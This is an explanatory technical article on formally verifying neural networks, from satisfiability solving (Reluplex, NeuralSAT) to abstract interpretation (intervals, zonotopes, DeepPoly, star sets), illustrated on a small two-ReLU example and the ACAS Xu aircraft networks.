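# Formal verification of learned systems: how programming languages, optimisation, security, robotics and machine learning built one research area

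## What it means to verify a learned system

Formally verifying a learned system means proving mathematically that a trained neural network, or a machine it controls, has a stated property for every input in some set. The set is usually infinite. It might contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph, or every position and speed at which another aircraft might approach. Engineers usually judge a network by running it on examples and counting the mistakes, but a proof also covers inputs that nobody ran.

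*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) dates the first attempts to verify neural networks to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics. Work picked up after 2013, when machine learning researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make an accurate network misclassify it. Researchers in automated reasoning, programming languages, optimisation, computer security, robotics and control, and machine learning then took up the same basic problem, each group with its own methods and vocabulary.

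### A network as a function

A feedforward neural network takes a list of numbers and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a definite mathematical function f. An image classifier, for example, takes pixel intensities as inputs and outputs one score per class, and the highest score determines the label.

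A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output is enough to show how most verification methods work:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1.

One can work out its behaviour by hand. If both sums are positive, the x2 terms cancel and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only x1 + x2 is positive, y equals that sum, which is also at most 2, and the same holds if only x1 − x2 is positive. If neither is positive, y = 0. So the true range of y is [0, 2], and y reaches 2 exactly when x1 = 1, whatever the value of x2. It follows that y stays below 3.5 and also below 2.5. Both properties are useful because a method that computes only rough bounds on y may be able to prove the first but not the second.

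Rough bounds matter because the case analysis above does not scale. Two ReLUs give four cases, and n ReLUs can give up to 2^n. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) aims to verify aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each. Checking up to 2^300 cases one at a time is infeasible, so a verifier must either rule out most of them early or cover many at once with coarser reasoning.

### The verification problem

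Write P for a condition on inputs and Q for a condition on outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether the following is true:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

P and Q together make up the specification, or property. In the running example, P is the condition that x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and Q is the condition that y < 2.5. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a more practical example from a system that advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid an intruder. The network scores each manoeuvre, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score. One property is that if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying much more slowly than the unmanned aircraft, the score for doing nothing is below 1,500.

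A counterexample is an input that meets P and whose output violates Q. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that, because a single counterexample refutes the property, verifiers in practice work on the negated question. They check whether there is any x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If no such x exists, the property holds.

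A verifier can therefore answer that the property holds, that it fails (with a counterexample), or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. Useful incomplete verifiers give up some precision for speed. Suppose a method can establish only that y lies in [0, 3]. It can prove y < 3.5 but must answer "unknown" for y < 2.5, although that property is also true.

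Researchers care more about soundness than completeness, since a false proof is worse than none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a scoring rule of ten points for a correct answer, zero for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. To test completeness, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct problems whose answers they have already established mathematically, so they can see when a verifier fails to prove something true.

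Most of this literature studies local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of those of x. Suppose the running example is an alarm that sounds when y exceeds 1. At the input (0.8, 0), y is 1.6, so the alarm sounds. For δ below 0.3, every input within δ gives a y of at least 2·(0.8 − δ), which is more than 1, so the alarm is locally robust there. At δ = 0.3, the input (0.5, 0) is a counterexample, because it is within δ of (0.8, 0) but y is exactly 1 and the alarm does not sound.

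### Testing, attacking and estimating

Testing means running f on chosen inputs and checking the outputs, so each test shows only whether a property holds for one input. Before anyone tried proofs on the aircraft system, its developers had run it through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that even this many cannot show that a continuous function has no faults between the tested points. In the running example, the property "y stays below 1.99" is false, but only about one input in 400 violates it, so 100 random tests will all pass about 78% of the time.

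An attack searches for counterexamples more purposefully than random testing does. It typically follows the slope of the network's output towards inputs that bring the network closer to an error, and it finds counterexamples that random tests would miss. These are as valid as counterexamples from a verifier, but a failed attack does not show that none exist, because the search may have stopped in the wrong place. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *SoundnessBench*. They trained networks towards two conflicting goals, which were to give a wrong label, by a small margin, at certain inputs picked beforehand and to resist attacks at all other nearby inputs. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still found a counterexample, which left 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks could not find. Any verifier that reports one of these cases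 as robust is wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in several leading verifiers whose methods are sound in theory.

Someone hid the counterexamples in these networks on purpose, and a normally trained network may have fewer hidden counterexamples. But a failed attack looks the same in both cases, so it cannot prove that either kind of network has no counterexamples.

Statistical evaluation estimates how often the property fails. If 3,000 independent random inputs produce no violation, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a thousand violates the property. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the method needs no access to the network's weights and, with suitable sampling, scales to modern networks that are far too large for proofs. However, the result depends on how the samples were drawn. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which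 records discussions among researchers, such guarantees can miss rare events and rest on assumptions about the input distribution that may not hold in use.

The two kinds of claim can differ greatly, as the property "y stays below 2" shows. The property is false because y equals 2 all along the edge x1 = 1. But that edge has no area, so the property holds with probability one when x1 and x2 are drawn uniformly at random, and no amount of sampling would be expected to reveal the problem. This hardly matters for random sensor noise, but it matters a great deal if an adversary picks the input, because the adversary can choose a point on the edge.

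A middle position is to prove bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for a given input distribution in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They use samples to decide where to divide the input space, then identify safe and unsafe regions whose probabilities determine the lower and upper bounds. These bounds are guaranteed only for the assumed distribution. Worst-case proofs don't need a distribution, but they take a lot of computation on large networks and still require someone to specify which inputs are possible.

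### Why program verification did not simply carry over

In 1949, long before anyone verified learned systems, Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. He broke the routine into single instructions, proved a property of each and combined the results. Albarghouthi remarks that proofs about programs still follow this pattern, as do proofs about neural networks. Networks are easier to verify in one respect, because they have no open-ended loops and the number of steps they will take is known in advance.

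Program verification relies heavily on structure that a programmer writes into the code, such as branches that correspond to decisions and variables that stand for something. A network's code is a series of multiplications and additions, much the same for a cat detector as for an autopilot, and the weights distinguish the two. Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, concludes that the usual measures of how thoroughly a program has been exercised, such as the share of lines or branches executed, cannot apply. In the running example, any single input executes every operation, so one test would count as complete coverage. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) discusses an early substitute, which counts the units whose values exceed a threshold, and objects that this count can miss the network's logic because that logic sits in complex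 arrangements of many units.

The lack of a specification was arguably the bigger obstacle. Factorial has a mathematical definition independent of Turing's program, so the program could be checked against it. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, and if somebody had one there would be little reason to train a network. A 2003 survey, quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, found that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". The post discusses a verifier that Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published in 2010, which proved that the output of a very small network stayed within fixed bounds. It fairly objects that anybody who needs such bounds can add a line of code that clamps the output. The post's author also could not see what "safe"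 would mean for a classifier.

Controllers were a partial exception. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the engineers who designed the aircraft system knew enough about collision avoidance to write down properties for its networks. Image classifiers had no engineers who could write down comparable properties.

### Adversarial examples as a specification

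Machine learning researchers filled this gap without trying to write a specification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye, yet the network labelled every altered image in one set "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples.

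A network can appear robust when tested with random noise and still fail on smaller changes chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues found this in a network for handwritten digits that misclassified only 1.64% of test images. Optimised changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image does not find efficiently.

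The discovery also implied a property that could be written down. Nobody can define "dog", but if people agree that a photograph shows a dog, it will still show a dog after an imperceptible change. Every image within δ of that photograph should therefore get the same label. This property, called local robustness, has the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))" and makes sense for any classifier, whatever its classes. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that because the property covers inputs that are in no dataset, a network cannot learn it from data alone, so someone has to state it.

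Szegedy and colleagues also sketched a possible guarantee. They computed a limit on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, and multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole network. If the product is small enough, no adversarial examples can exist. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the limits they computed for eight layers ran from 2.75 to 11. Their product is roughly 790,000, which is far too large to rule out adversarial examples. A large limit does not show that they exist either, so the calculation was inconclusive.

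Local robustness is a weak property. A network that gives every image the same label satisfies it everywhere, and a network can be robust around a photograph that it misclassifies. The property also covers only inputs within a chosen distance δ of those on a chosen list. Still, it gave the different communities a common formula. Researchers in automated reasoning treated it as a satisfiability question, those in programming languages as a program analysis, in optimisation as a minimisation, in security as a defence, in robotics and control as a property of a machine in motion, and in machine learning as a training objective.

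## Searching for a counterexample: satisfiability solving

Researchers in automated reasoning had spent decades building programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, and they recast verification as such a search. The formula describes a counterexample by stating that the input meets P, that the network maps this input to the output y, and that y violates Q. If the formula is satisfiable, a counterexample exists, and if it is unsatisfiable, the property holds.

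In the running example, write z1 and z2 for the numbers that enter the two ReLUs, and r1 and r2 for the numbers that come out. To check that y stays below 2.5, one asks whether these constraints have a common solution:

- x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- r1 = ReLU(z1) and r2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = r1 + r2 and y ≥ 2.5

Everything except the ReLU line is linear. A ReLU is either active (z ≥ 0 and r = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0 and r = 0), and each case is linear.

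A SAT solver can handle choices like these. It is a program that decides whether a formula with true-or-false variables can be made true. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, trace modern SAT solvers back to DPLL, a 1961 procedure named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. DPLL guesses a value for one variable, works out what else must then be true or false, and changes an earlier guess when it reaches a contradiction. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines DPLL with a theory solver for another kind of constraint, here linear arithmetic, in an approach called DPLL(T). For a network, the SAT part chooses which ReLUs are active, and the theory solver checks whether any real numbers satisfy the resulting constraints.

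General-purpose SMT solvers did badly on neural networks. Katz and colleagues tested four of them on eight simple satisfiable queries about the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver working on a mixed-integer version of the problem, solved three quickly but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for neural networks, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

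### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The name "Reluplex" combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard method for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The method picks an out-of-bounds variable, moves it back, and adjusts other variables so that the equations stay true. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction needed to bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

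Reluplex extends this tolerance to the ReLUs. It treats z and r as separate variables, lets r differ from max(0, z) for a while, and repairs the mismatch later by changing one of the two. Suppose one asks whether y can reach 1.5 in the running example. Starting from zero everywhere, Reluplex's rules allow the following run:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | r1 | z2 | r2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
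| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y, using r1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | r1 does not match z1 |
| Raise z1, using x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1; r2 does not match z2 |
| Lower x1, using x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | r2 does not match z2 |
| Raise r2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The input (1, 0.5) is therefore a counterexample to "y stays below 1.5", and the search found it without splitting into the active and inactive cases.

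Repairs alone cannot prove a property, because they may continue forever when no solution exists. Reluplex also tightens bounds during the search, which is enough to prove the property "y stays below 2.5". Neither r1 nor r2 can exceed 2. If y is at least 2.5, then r1 must be at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is active. The same argument shows that the second is active. With both active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the property holds.

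When the bounds do not determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive, Reluplex can split the problem into those two cases. It does so after trying to repair the same ReLU five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment, and explores the active case first. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to fix all the others. The procedure is sound and complete in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

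### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the instance.

To show that verification is this hard, Katz and colleagues translated into it a problem already known to be NP-complete. In 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with four variables, which in other letters reads:

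(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not A" becomes 1 − A, and a clause with entries a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clause values, so here the output reaches 3 exactly when the formula is true. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives an output of 3. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such outputs are reachable could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

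Network inputs, however, are real numbers. If every input is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause comes out as 1, and any formula looks satisfiable. So the network needs an extra part that rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues included one, but Sälzer and Lange found that it lets through every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes, in effect, |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

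Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that one can check a solution quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed running the network on the counterexample, without ruling out that its coordinates might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check a list of which ReLUs are active. Given that list, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming solves those in polynomial time. Verification is therefore tractable for any fixed number of ReLUs, however large the rest of the network, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Depth matters little, since the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

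NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many instances can be solved in practice. The 2026 competition included a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the benchmark's designer knows which, so it can also expose verifiers that give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable, which requires ruling out every case instead of finding one example.

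### The aircraft networks

Reluplex became well known through its tests on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the options "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks applies.

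Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Reluplex proved the one about a distant, slow intruder on 41 networks in about four and a half days in total, and timed out on the other four. The proofs needed roughly 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2^300 possible combinations. Another property, on a single network, took just over two days.

After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which one network's output differed from the lookup table's. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even for distant intruders. Further review found this behaviour acceptable, so the property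 was at fault. A counterexample shows that a network violates its specification, but someone still has to decide which of the two to change.

The competition uses the same networks and properties. Tools check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47: α,β-CROWN (from a team led by the University of Illinois), PyRAT (from the French research institute CEA-List) and Vibecheck (which researchers at Stony Brook University created with an AI coding agent). CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, solved 184 and NeuralSAT solved 183. Many instances now take seconds, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

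Faster hardware accounts for some of this, since all five tools ran on machines with graphics processors, but the methods also changed. The three tools with perfect scores rely heavily on computing bounds for whole sets of inputs at once, a technique that came from other communities. NeuralSAT is the only one of the five built around the SMT design. ACAS Xu has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best verifiers.

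### Learning from contradictions

Marabou is the direct successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the tool began as a re-implementation from scratch, with its own linear programming engine and only limited reasoning about the network as a whole. Later versions added bound propagation, which computes bounds on the network's values layer by layer.

Duong and colleagues argue that this line of work left out the techniques that let SAT solvers scale. Reluplex and Planet, another early verifier, moved the choice between active and inactive from the SAT part to the theory solver, which split only when necessary. This avoided many splits but lost most of the benefit of clause learning, in which a solver records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it. Reluplex did analyse contradictions, but used the result to undo several splits at once. Duong and colleagues' verifier,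 NeuralSAT, moves the choice back into the SAT part.

Backward reasoning from y ≥ 2.5 settled the running example without any guesses, so illustrating clause learning on it requires a simpler solver. This solver computes bounds only forwards from the inputs, and finds an exact solution to the linear constraints, or shows that none exists, only after it has fixed both ReLUs. A1 stands for "the first ReLU is active" and A2 for "the second ReLU is active".

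1. The forward bounds allow y to be as large as 4, so y ≥ 2.5 looks possible. The solver guesses that A1 is false. Then r1 = 0 and y = r2, which is at most 2. This is a contradiction, and A1 is the only guess in force, so the solver records the clause "A1" and withdraws the guess.
2. A1 must now be true, and the forward bounds still allow y to reach 4. The solver guesses that A2 is false. Then y = r1, which is at most 2, and the solver records the clause "A2".
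3. With both ReLUs active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. The solver has no guesses left to withdraw, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

This saves almost nothing on two ReLUs. But if the network had ten more ReLUs that had no effect on y, and the solver guessed those first, plain backtracking could repeat the same proof, that the first ReLU cannot be inactive, for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of those guesses. A solver that traces the contradiction to A1 alone needs to prove this only once. In larger networks, a learned clause usually involves several ReLUs, for instance "the third and the seventeenth cannot both be inactive".

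NeuralSAT can also avoid a guess when a new bound determines whether a ReLU is active. In Duong and colleagues' small example network, learning that one ReLU must be active raises the lower bound on the other above zero, so the solver never has to guess about it. NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time, dropping all its guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned, in case a different order of guesses works better. Clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems it verified on one difficult benchmark by 53%. A follow-up paper, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), adapts the same design in a verifier called VeriStable.

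NeuralSAT came fourth of 13 tools in the main track of the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues also list 94 penalties against it for results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, none of them on ACAS Xu.

The idea of reusing contradictions has spread. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, describe how Marabou and α,β-CROWN both now record combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that they have ruled out, and use them to discard other cases. Davis and Wu's method also looks for such combinations before the search reaches them. It tries each undecided ReLU in both states with a quick bound computation. If one state is impossible, the other must hold, and if one state forces a second ReLU into a particular state, the method records that as a rule. With this step, the two verifiers proved up to 34% more instances unsatisfiable.

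### When a complete method runs out of time

If a complete verifier reaches its time limit before finding an answer, the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample, just as when an incomplete verifier returns "unknown". The competition scores the two outcomes the same.

Neither result means that the property is probably false. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic incomplete verifier that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting any cases. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. The complete tools' results show that the property was true in 85 of the 94 instances it left open, or about nine in ten. The proportion could be very different for other networks or properties.

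The two outcomes do differ in what the user can do next. Running a complete verifier for longer may settle the question, whereas an incomplete one that has finished will give the same answer again unless the user changes its settings. Reluplex ran out of time on five ACAS Xu instances in 2017, and three tools solved all five in 2026. However, the user cannot tell beforehand how much longer a search will take.

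An interrupted search may also have proved part of the property. If the solver in the running example had stopped after its first contradiction, it would already have shown that y stays below 2.5 whenever x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which covers half of the inputs. This partial result is lost if the solver reports only "timeout".

When a verifier times out on some inputs, it can give only a range for the share of inputs on which a classifier is robust. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers that their developer trained to be easier to verify and then checked for local robustness with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. The classifier with the most timeouts was correct and provably robust on 60.28% of its test images, and the verifier timed out on another 14.33%. The true share is therefore at least 60.28% and could be as high as 74.61%.

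Proving robustness over a smaller region is often faster. Katz and colleagues needed about four hours to prove that one ACAS Xu network was locally robust around a particular input at δ = 0.1, but only six seconds at δ = 0.01. A user facing a timeout can shrink the region until a proof succeeds, but then has to judge whether the guarantee for the smaller region is still useful.

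## Enclosing all outputs: abstraction from programming languages

Researchers in programming languages compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain every output, and check whether the whole set satisfies Q, rather than searching for one bad input.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 for ordinary programs. It replaces each set of values that a variable might take with a simple shape that contains it, such as an interval, and gives every operation a rule for computing an output shape from its input shapes. If a lies in [0, 1] and b lies in [2, 5], then a + b lies in [2, 6]. The output shape must include every value that can occur, but it may also include others.

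More exactly, let γ(s) be the set of points inside a shape s. A rule f# for an operation f is sound if, for every shape s,

f(γ(s)) ⊆ γ(f#(s)).

Sound rules can be chained, so a sound rule for each layer gives a sound analysis of the whole network. If the final shape lies inside Q, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Q, the answer is "unknown", because the rules may have added those points.

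### Intervals, and refining them

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) applied this framework to a network for an industrial robot arm. The network took the arm's six joint angles and predicted the position of its hand along one axis. In all 141 training examples, the hand was within 0.35 metres of the centre, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the predictions also stayed within a fixed range.

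Their hidden units used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLUs. They covered the curve with boxes of width p. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across each box, which determines how tall the boxes must be. A solver then looked for a counterexample in the boxed version of the network. Whenever it found one, they ran the real network on the same input. If the real output was within the allowed range, the counterexample was spurious, so they made the boxes narrower and tried again.

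This loop is called abstraction refinement. In most versions, the spurious counterexample also determines where to add detail, but here it only triggered a finer covering everywhere. The tool proved a range of ±0.6 metres on the first attempt, in under a second, and ±0.575 metres after 11 rounds, in about six seconds. For ±0.55 metres it found a real counterexample, so the network sometimes placed the hand well outside the range of its training data. Pulina and Tacchella also found that adding spurious counterexamples to the training data produced safer networks.

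Intervals are easy to apply to the running example. For ReLU, the rule turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

1. x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2].
2. r1 and r2 therefore lie in [0, 2].
3. Their sum y lies in [0, 4].

The true range is [0, 2], so y < 3.5 and y < 2.5 both hold, but the interval upper bound of 4 proves neither. For y to reach 4, r1 and r2 would both have to be 2, but r1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and r2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds each quantity separately and discards the dependencies between them. For the same reason, it gives [−1, 1] for x − x when x lies in [0, 1], although x − x is always 0.

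### AI2 and zonotopes

Pulina and Tacchella explicitly followed the Cousots' framework of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks in 2010, although Urban's course slides, *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (2024), call the 2018 system AI2 the first to do so. AI2 made it possible to verify much larger networks. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, wrote rules for the common layers of image classifiers that work with any of several shapes, including boxes (an interval for each coordinate), zonotopes and general polyhedra.

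A zonotope describes each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms e1, e2, ..., each between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a noise term vary together, so zonotopes preserve some of the relationships between quantities that intervals discard. Zonotopes represent multiplication by weights and addition exactly. For a ReLU, AI2 cuts the zonotope at z = 0, keeps the positive part, sets z to zero in the negative part and encloses the two results in a new zonotope. The cut and the final enclosure can both add points, since a piece of a zonotope is not usually a zonotope. AI2 can also keep several zonotopes instead of merging them immediately, which is slower but more precise.

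In one test, Gehr and colleagues considered every way of brightening the 84 lightest pixels in an image of the digit 8. With floating-point pixel values, there are more than 10^1154 such images. AI2 proved in a single pass that a convolutional network labelled all of them "8". The largest network they tested had 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI2 took a few minutes to verify properties that took Reluplex hours. Unlike Reluplex, AI2 is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that holds.

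Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the cutting and merging with a rule designed for ReLUs. Their verifier, DeepZ, handled a network with 88,500 hidden units. If z can be either negative or positive, with l < 0 < u, the rule is

r = λz + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −lu/(2(u − l)) and e is a new noise term.

This places r in a sloping band around the ReLU's graph. In the running example x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

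- r1 = 0.5(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5e3
- r2 = 0.5(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5e4
- y = r1 + r2 = e1 + 1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4

The e2 terms cancel, which does not happen with interval arithmetic. So y lies in [1 − 2, 1 + 2] = [−1, 3], which proves y < 3.5.

The lower bound, however, is worse than the interval's. A sum of two ReLUs can never be negative, but at z = −2 the band allows r to be as low as −1. So one cannot simply rank the shapes from worst to best, even though every box is also a zonotope, because the bounds depend on the rule as well as the shape. A verifier can run both analyses and keep the overlap, here [0, 3], because each result contains every true output.

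### DeepPoly

DeepPoly obtains [0, 3] directly. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, give each quantity one lower and one upper bound that are linear expressions in earlier quantities, along with an ordinary interval. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper bound is the straight line

r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

DeepPoly uses r ≥ 0 as the lower bound when u ≤ −l and r ≥ z otherwise, because this choice leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper bounds.

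Singh and colleagues' own worked example happens to contain the running example as its first part. The areas are equal there, so they choose r ≥ 0. The upper bounds are r1 ≤ 0.5z1 + 1 and r2 ≤ 0.5z2 + 1. DeepPoly then replaces each quantity with its bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. This step is called back-substitution:

y = r1 + r2 ≤ 0.5z1 + 0.5z2 + 2 = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

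The lower bounds give y ≥ 0. If DeepPoly had chosen r ≥ z for both ReLUs, it would have derived only y ≥ 2·x1, and so y ≥ −2.

Both lower bounds on r are true, and keeping both would be more precise, but doing so at each ReLU multiplies the number of expressions for later layers. Two ReLUs give four lower bounds on y, and a sum over p ReLUs gives 2^p. With one lower and one upper bound per ReLU, the computation needed to bound a single quantity grows only with the number of layers and the square of the widest layer's size. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a later version that ran up to 170 times faster and handled networks with up to 967,000 neurons. Machine learning researchers arrived at essentially the same bounds through optimisation, in a method called CROWN.

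Dividing up the inputs is another way to refine DeepPoly. A single enclosure of all the rotated images was too loose to prove that a classifier tolerates rotation, so Singh and colleagues split the range of angles into small pieces and proved the property for each piece. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) instead uses the part of the enclosure that appears to violate the property to guide the refinement.

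### Star sets

A star set starts from the same idea as a zonotope but allows linear constraints that link the noise terms. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points of the form

c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the matrix P and vector q restrict the coefficients α. Star sets have two common ReLU rules. The exact rule splits the star into two copies, adding z ≥ 0 to one, and adding z ≤ 0 and setting r to zero in the other. The approximate rule keeps a single star, makes r a new coefficient, and adds both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, along with DeepPoly's upper line.

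On the running example, the exact rule produces the four cases from the hand calculation and the true range [0, 2]. The approximate rule gives [0, 3], the same as DeepPoly, but because it keeps both lower bounds on each ReLU, it can also prove that y is never less than 2·x1 (last column).

| Shape and rule | Range of y | y < 3.5 | y < 2.5 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | unknown | unknown | proved | unknown |
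| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [−1, 3] | proved | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| DeepPoly | [0, 3] | proved | unknown | proved | unknown |
| Star, approximate | [0, 3] | proved | unknown | proved | proved |
| Star, exact | [0, 2] | proved | proved | proved | proved |

The extra precision takes more time, because finding the range of a star means solving linear programs, and the exact rule can double the number of stars at every undecided ReLU. None of the single-shape methods in the table proves y < 2.5, because each encloses the two ReLUs separately. At the input (1, 0), for instance, z1 and z2 are both 1, but the upper lines allow r1 and r2 to be 1.5 each. Enclosing the pair together would prove the property, since r1 + r2 never exceeds 2. Urban lists two later methods that enclose small groups of ReLUs like this.

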